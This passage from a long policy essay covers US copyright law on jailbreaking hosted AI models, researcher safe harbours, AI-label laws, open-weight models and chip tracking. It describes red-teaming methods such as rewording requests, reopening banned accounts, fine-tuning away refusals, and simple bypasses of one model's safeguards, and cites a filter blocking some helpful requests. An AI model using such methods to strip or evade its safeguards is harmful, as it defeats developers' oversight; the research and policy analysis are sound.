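Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with this last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she recommended against the exemption because she concluded that the ban on circumvention probably did not apply to the researchers' work. She also thought the work would be fair use, if it involved anyone's copyright at all. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in October 2024.

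Section 1201 protects a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". To qualify, the measure must normally require a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, before getting access. A password and the key in a DVD player are both information of this kind. Perlmutter applied the test to three obstacles the researchers had described.

| Obstacle | How researchers dealt with it | Perlmutter's view |
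|---|---|---|
| Account check | Logged in with valid details, sometimes on a new account after a ban | Controls access, but a valid login does not circumvent it |
| Rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time) | Paused between requests, or used several internet addresses | Does not control access in the legal sense, and neither method is likely to be circumvention |
| Safeguards | Worded requests so that the safeguards failed, or trained the model further | Do not control access in the legal sense, and wording a request does not seem to be circumvention |

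Hacking a login system could violate section 1201, but nobody had proposed to do that. Most federal trial courts that had considered the question held that someone who enters a valid password without permission has not circumvented anything. The password check has worked as designed, even if the user deceived the provider.

To stay within a rate limit, a user has to wait but doesn't have to supply any information. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to make a program pause after an error message, so Perlmutter considered pausing closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. She also doubted the claim that switching internet addresses was circumvention, citing a case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain internet companies but left other routes open.

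A model's safeguards do not require a key either. Anyone with an account can type any request, and the model will answer an almost unlimited variety of them. Perlmutter added that the line between allowed and forbidden requests is blurred. In a 200-request test she cited, a safeguard blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful requests but also 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones. The blurred line is a weaker argument than the absence of a key, because the law can still protect an unreliable lock, as the DVD case showed.

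### Two kinds of jailbreak

Perlmutter distinguished jailbreaking a phone, which opens up its operating system, from jailbreaking a model, which only involves sending it a request. She found no evidence that the system processes this request differently from any other, or that the request removes or disables the safeguards. If the provider punishes the user, it does so under its terms of service.

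A court could disagree. The Ninth Circuit held that Blizzard's Warden, which scanned players' computers, controlled access to World of Warcraft, even though the players it disconnected had valid accounts. An AI provider could argue that a classifier that scans a conversation and cuts it off works in much the same way. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters.

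The provider would still have to identify a copyrighted work to which the safeguard controls access. Blizzard could point to the images and sounds of its game. Perlmutter noted that it was unsettled whether copyright covers AI models, and that people who use a hosted model may never gain access to the model itself. The model's answers are also unlikely to qualify, because the Copyright Office does not recognize copyright in a machine's unaided output.

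A system prompt is a better candidate for copyright protection, since people usually write it. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompts to extract OpenEvidence's confidential instructions. It sued under section 1201 and under trade-secret, computer-misuse and contract law. The suit shows that a company may invoke section 1201 against prompts despite Perlmutter's reasoning, although a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias is not copying a competitor's instructions.

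### Why an exemption would not have helped

The researchers' examples suggested that providers, rather than section 1201, were hindering their work. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201, or that fear of the law had stopped the team studying Ernie.

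An exemption lets a farmer break the lock on her own tractor, which the manufacturer cannot take back, but a researcher with an exemption would still depend on the provider of a hosted model. The provider could close her account and refuse her email address and credit card. It could also change the model during her experiment without telling her, or withhold technical data it used to supply. Perlmutter therefore attributed the problem to the provider's control of a closed service.

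The supporters' draft did not solve this problem. Its fullest version protected research on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. The researchers who needed help were testing hosted models without permission, and researchers with permission would not need an exemption. NTIA noticed this and removed both conditions from the wording it recommended.

Perlmutter also worried that an exemption would imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. NTIA agreed with her about all but one of the activities the researchers had described. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council welcomed the clarification. The clarification helps more people than the exemption would have, because it does not depend on a user's purpose. But it is based on what Perlmutter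 called a thin record, and a judge who hears better evidence could decide differently.

### Models on one's own machine

Perlmutter limited her analysis to hosted services because the supporters had shown no case in which section 1201 hindered research on models people run themselves. A paper they cited instead found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, since nobody could close a tester's account for examining them.

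Much of Perlmutter's reasoning about safeguards applies at least as well to an open-weight model. Its trained refusals do not require a key, and a person who has downloaded the parameters already has the whole model, just as buyers of Lexmark's printers already had the printer program. She also doubted that section 1201 would stop someone from giving a model further training that weakens its refusals. People who train a model for harmless purposes sometimes weaken its refusals by accident, which suggests that the earlier training is not much of a barrier.

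The answer could be different for a model that a manufacturer encrypts and installs in a phone, car or camera. The statute's definition of circumvention includes descrambling and decrypting, and a decryption key is the kind of information that an access control requires. If copyright covers the model or the program around it, a researcher who decrypts it to test for bias may be breaking the law. The security exemption would help her if she were looking for a security flaw, and the phone exemption would let her install other software, but neither clearly covers a test for bias. She may therefore run a greater risk under section 1201 with a device she owns than with a chatbot she reaches through an account.

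### Computer-misuse law and contracts

A tester also has to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids access to a computer without authorization. The government can prosecute offenders, and companies that suffer certain losses can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was improper. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge had held that researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job websites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the act merely by breaking the websites' terms.

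These decisions suggest that someone who jailbreaks a model from an account in good standing probably does not violate the act. The risk is greater after a ban. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet address. A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension may be in a similar position, even though Perlmutter thought section 1201 did not apply. She said she was not approving of the practice.

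Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy does not prevent a company from suing, and because it refers to security flaws, it is unclear whether it also protects people who test for bias.

Breach of contract is a more common risk, because providers' terms often forbid the research. A provider that sues normally has to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few hundred test questions may not cause one. The provider can close the researcher's account without going to court, so a researcher has more reason to fear suspension than a lawsuit.

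### A promise from the provider

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, several of whom also supported the petition, asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts, since legal protection alone would not keep an account open. Because criminals might pose as researchers, the paper suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants. It also called for a fair way to appeal suspensions. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

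Such a promise addresses the obstacle that an exemption could not remove, because it comes from the company that controls the account. For the same reason, it depends on that company keeping its word. When the proposal appeared, some companies already protected people who reported security flaws, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrass a company needs someone else to make that decision.

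Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to some research on model safety. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. These programmes pay people to look for the failures that worry the company most, which may not include racial bias. They can also restrict publication. OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement when it offered a reward in 2025 for jailbreaking its biology safeguards.

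HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes and had supported Weiss's petition, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The authorization matters because liability under the computer-misuse act depends on it. But adoption is voluntary, so researchers still have to check each company's position before testing its model.

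### The 2026–2027 round

The Copyright Office began its next round of exemptions in June 2026. It published its detailed notice on 28 October and grouped the contested requests into ten classes (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The Register plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers opposed renewing that exemption, and it must now go through the full procedure.

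Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, identifies six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, software in smart TVs that recognizes what people are watching, two sets of requests about video games, and repair. None of the six is about testing AI models. The Office intends to renew the security-research exemption.

AI did come up in the discussion of two other renewals. These exemptions let academic researchers at non-profit institutions break digital locks on films and books to analyse large collections by computer. According to Gayed, the Office told a publishers' association that this includes compiling data sets to train AI models. A university researcher may therefore break a lock to help build a model, within the exemptions' limits, but no specific exemption covers breaking one to test a model for bias. The deadline for new petitions passed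 on 24 August, so anyone who did not apply will normally have to wait for the exemptions due in 2030.

### Laws against removing AI labels

Some lawmakers have borrowed the form of section 1201 to keep people from removing the labels on AI-generated content. These labels may be visible notices or hidden marks that software can read. American copyright law already had a similar rule in section 1202, which forbids people to remove an author's name and certain other information from a work, but only if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright.

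China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, are closer to section 1201 because they cover both tampering with labels and the tools for it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or supply tools or services for doing so. The rules also allow a kind of override, in which a user can ask a provider for content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months.

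California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to place hidden marks in the images, video and sound their systems generate. They must also withdraw the licence of any business that they know has disabled this function. In 2025 legislators postponed these duties to August 2026. They also added a rule, effective January 2027, that bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping certain data about a file's origin. These requirements apply to companies, so an ordinary user who removes a mark from a picture does not break them. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires providers to mark AI-generated content but contains no general ban on removing the marks.

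The COPIED Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would apply to individuals too. It would punish people who knowingly remove information about a file's origin to further an unfair or deceptive practice. That condition would spare many honest users, whereas section 1201 can apply to a teacher who unlocks a film without an exemption. A ban on tools is harder to limit in this way, because a program that deletes hidden data from pictures can remove an AI label but can also keep a photographer from revealing where she lives.

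## Open-weight models: when the user holds the whole machine (2023–2026)

California's rule on withdrawing licences works only if the AI provider still has some power over the business that disabled its labels, and a developer gives up most of that power when it publishes a model's parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a computer with no internet connection, train it further and keep it indefinitely. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost the model at once. No government could have done the same to people who had downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month.

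If the network administrator downloaded a model, she would also avoid most of the safeguards that had kept her from getting a program to test her web server.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider can close her account | The developer has to enforce a licence in court |
| System prompt | The provider and the software company write it | She writes it |
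| Trained refusals | She can reword her request | She can train the model to stop refusing |
| Filters | The provider runs them | None, unless she installs them |
| Review of conversations | The provider does it | Nobody outside her firm sees them |

Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop, but the user may not have a computer large enough for the best ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary PC can hold in memory. Many people use such a model through a company that hosts it. When the weights came out, the programmer Willison (2026) counted seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each company can add its own filters, but a customer who dislikes one company's rules can move to another.

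### Refusals do not survive further training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that a little further training removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2, which people could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train on OpenAI's servers. The training cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less, so a school that adapts a model to tutor its pupils could damage the safeguards without noticing. Refusals are probably easy to remove because refusal training changes what a model tends to say but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

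Researchers have since designed more than a dozen ways to make refusals last. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four open-weight models by trying to undo the protection with further training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, one method kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs produced a harmful model only by making it less capable, and so less useful to a criminal. Even so, the developer has to choose a protection before release, after which an attacker can decide how long to keep training the model.

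*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 small models against nine kinds of tampering. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind while keeping at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general ability. Large models cost more to alter, but not prohibitively more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that altering GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model and one of the most capable that anyone can download, would take a few thousand dollars of computing.

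Developers seldom publish such tests of their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported before release what malicious training could do to it.

### One altered copy is enough

The Palladium engineers' darknet argument applies to these models with little change, because anyone can get a copy, alter it and share it. One person with the skill and money can remove the refusals and share the result, so nobody else has to repeat the work. People already exchange altered versions of popular models, some advertised as "uncensored".

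Releasing a model only to selected people is not a reliable way around this. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the parameters for anyone to download, and Meta sent takedown requests but could not recover the copies. A hosted model is more like the confidential memo that the engineers excluded from their argument, because few people ever handle the file, though a single theft could change that.

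### How much harm a copy adds

The owner of a film loses sales when it leaks, but the developer of an open-weight model loses little if the model runs without safeguards, because the developer was already giving the file away. Any harm falls mainly on strangers, and how much harm there is depends on the knowledge the model contains and on what a criminal could have used instead.

Suppose that n₀ people a year attempt some crime with the tools they already have, and that each succeeds with probability q₀. A new model changes these numbers to n₁ and q₁. If each success does harm H, the model adds

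(n₁ × q₁ − n₀ × q₀) × H

If 1,000 people try to cause some harm and the model raises their success rate from 2 to 2.1 percent, one more person succeeds. If the model also leads another 100 people to try, there are about three more successes in total. That increase would justify a substantial restriction if each success were an epidemic, but not if each were a stolen password.

OpenAI could make this kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But other open-weight models, including an earlier Kimi, did about as well, which suggests that the release added little to what people could already download. However, every developer can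 reason this way. If ten releases each raise a criminal's success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, although together they have raised the rate by a full point.

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

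Later that month the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. The results, published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), were partly reassuring. In 41 tasks built on real flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

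GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap within weeks. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4 percent on the same set of browser tasks, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 78 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model with selected security firms.

The delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They concluded that the release significantly increased what attackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too. The security firm Irregular found that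 GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for any openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Real attackers use such models too. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The reports do not establish whether the attacker would have failed without it.

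Delaying access to a dangerous model can be useful, just as delaying piracy helps a film that earns most of its money in its first weeks. A model that can hack does less damage if defenders have a few months to repair their software first. Anthropic gave them a head start in April 2026 by restricting Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Delay is less useful against biological weapons because the human body can't be patched like software.

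### Leaving the dangerous material out

If further training can bring back what a model knows, a developer can try to make sure it never learns the dangerous part. Moonshot took a step in this direction with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it published in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the effect on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

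| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57-point improvement, about a sixth. Attackers could also get the missing skill from DeepSeek's model, so the cuts probably affected them even less. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably did not remove hacking from the text used to train the base model.

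In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the more thorough method with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, which was filtered for some of the models.

The filter first searched every document for terms on a list drawn from papers about dangerous biology, and it passed more than 90 percent of documents without further checks. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection. In the lighter version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

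O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as genetic work on viruses, choosing questions whose answers were harmless. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered one and about as well on everything else. They still lacked the knowledge after the researchers trained them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

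A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The models that O'Brien and colleagues used were also small, and they did not try to make them competitive. There is some evidence that filtering works on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Some developers of specialized biology models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

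According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer can identify and remove papers on virology, and most customers will not miss that knowledge. The skill of breaking into software is harder to separate from the skill of writing it. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company had intended. This overlap between skills may be why Moonshot's cuts achieved so little.

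Filtering also affects honest users differently than a lock does. A vaccine researcher with a filtered model has no restriction to remove and nobody to ask for an exemption. She has to teach the model the subject herself or apply to a provider for verified access to a hosted model.

Other engineers want to keep the knowledge in the model and lock the file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early schemes that would encrypt the parameters and let a graphics chip run or change them only after authorized decryption. This would work like a DVD player, which holds a key that its owner cannot read. Nobody has shown that these schemes work on the largest models.

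### For and against publishing the parameters

The AI Security Institute worries about open-weight models, but it also gives one of the clearest recent accounts of their benefits. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending any data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its own work and build on it without worrying that someone will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to the model's parameters, which lets researchers experiment on its inner workings without asking the developer's permission.

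Openness also helps push prices down. In the institute's tests, one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, and criminals can benefit from any saving too. But a business that only wants to summarize documents benefits a good deal when several companies compete to host the same model.

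The institute's case against openness is that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to notice misuse, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. A phone maker also loses some control when someone jailbreaks a phone, but only over that one device, whereas people can copy a downloaded model to any machine that can run it.

These arguments often concern different abilities. A hospital that wants private summaries does not need a model that can break into a network or help make a virus, so it could use an older or filtered model and lose little. The conflict is harder to avoid for programmers and security teams, because they want the best coding model available, and that model would also have many of the abilities an attacker wants. In biology, filtering has worked best and an accident could kill many strangers, so it is reasonable to expect developers to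 filter a model before publishing it.

### What a licence can do

A developer can attach conditions to a download. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 banned a list of harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model almost without restriction. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets conditions for companies that sell the model as a service, and some of them need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

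Such terms can protect the developer's income, because a large hosting company is easy to find and has money to lose. They do much less against misuse, because a criminal who removes a model's refusals will not be deterred by a contract, and the developer has no way to find out. The free software movement had to add a clause to GPL version 3 to get installation keys from device makers, but an open-weight release needs no key.

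Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with a partial exemption for open models. A developer that publishes its model's parameters under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that others must provide to regulators and customers. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as open if it requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

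The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the parameters. The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough measure of danger. For example, Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on the browser tasks by training an existing model further, which need not add many calculations to the total.

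The Act also does little to regulate people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but the developer cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

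### Chinese models in American products

The United States has mostly encouraged open-weight models. In July 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor their risks but not yet restrict them. By 2026 the best open models came from China, and American politicians worried more about who made them than about whether anyone should publish them. A bill that advanced in Congress that September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

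On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

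The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. American telephone companies bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen thought a model would be harder to remove, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warned that a model's training might affect its behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that Chinese developers were tightening their licences now that customers depended on them.

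The warning about hidden behaviour is the stronger of the two. A company that has all of a model's parameters still cannot read from them what the developer trained it to do, just as buyers of PCs with a TPM chip could not rule out a back door. The warning about dependence is only partly right. Alibaba cannot switch off or raise the price of the copy Airbnb already has, as the supplier of a hosted model could. But Airbnb will want newer versions, and the chairmen cite reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

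They made 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarizes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The government would support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Companies would list the AI components in their products, which would help a bank find out which model its chatbot uses. The list would not affect a burglar with a copy of GLM-5.3, and an equally capable American open-weight model would be just as useful to him.

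## Attestation returns in AI chips and data centres (2023–2026)

A developer cannot take back a model it has published, but training or running the largest models requires thousands of expensive chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought some in. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed making AI chips report where they are or what they are doing. These proposals rely on remote attestation, the signed report that Palladium's engineers had planned for the PC. Apple and other companies have meanwhile used attestation in the other direction, letting a phone check a company's server before sending it private data.

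### Locating a chip by the delay in its answer

Smuggled chips pass through many companies in several countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has too few resources to track them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A location check would instead test the chip directly. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, as a printer does with a cartridge, and measure how long the signed answer takes to come back.

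A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 travelling each way, and the chip is within 1,000 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer promised to keep the chip in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up. A radio link would be faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but would extend the limit only to 1,500 km.

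The check is better at ruling out smuggling than at proving it. A slow response may be due to a busy network, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no response. The check also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish two warehouses in the same city. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, so it does not require a new generation of hardware.

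Owners can use location reports too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources saying that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft.

### Chips that limit their own use

Some proposals go beyond location. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model held in their memory. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips to check whether a developer had told the truth about what it was training.

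In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, studied two limits that chips would enforce themselves. The first would stop a chip after a certain amount of use unless its owner obtained a new licence. The second would let chips exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group, so a buyer could run modest programs but could not link thousands of chips to train a large model.

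Nvidia has already sold chips with a usage limit. In 2021 it roughly halved the speed at which a new graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia then accidentally lifted the limit in a test version of its software, and by 2022 miners had a program that removed it from most of the affected cards.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted a much stricter limit. In 2025 he told Reuters he would propose both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. An expiring licence would eventually stop a smuggled chip even if it never went online, which a location check cannot do. But it would also stop a lawful buyer's chips if the licensing system failed or the US government, which made Anthropic withdraw a model in June 2026, decided to cut that buyer off.

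### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Foster and seven other House members from both parties introduced a bill that left out the start-up lock. It would have required chipmakers to build location verification into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

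The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Under the provisions quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify.

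The Commerce Department could therefore comply without using attestation. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, and recommends random visits. This is a good reason to combine audits with location checks, since the checks can run every hour and an auditor can find a chip that nobody has switched on.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

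The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Supporters say the bill forbids kill switches, but this clause does not prevent a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one. Foster already plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

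### Nvidia's own tracking software

China objected to these ideas before any of them became law. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits, contained back doors. Five days later Nvidia published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." In it David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that a phone's remote-wipe feature differs from a kill switch because it is optional software that the user controls.

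That December, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it also called optional. In the product, now named Fleet Intelligence, a program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's explanation for developers, the program collects evidence signed with certificates stored on the chip, and Nvidia's attestation service compares it with reference measurements. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

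Nvidia later moved to make the software compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies there had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no date. The software would let them verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 chips. By Reber's own test, the software is harder to defend now that some customers cannot decline it.

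The announcement also weakens the industry's claim that tracking may not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

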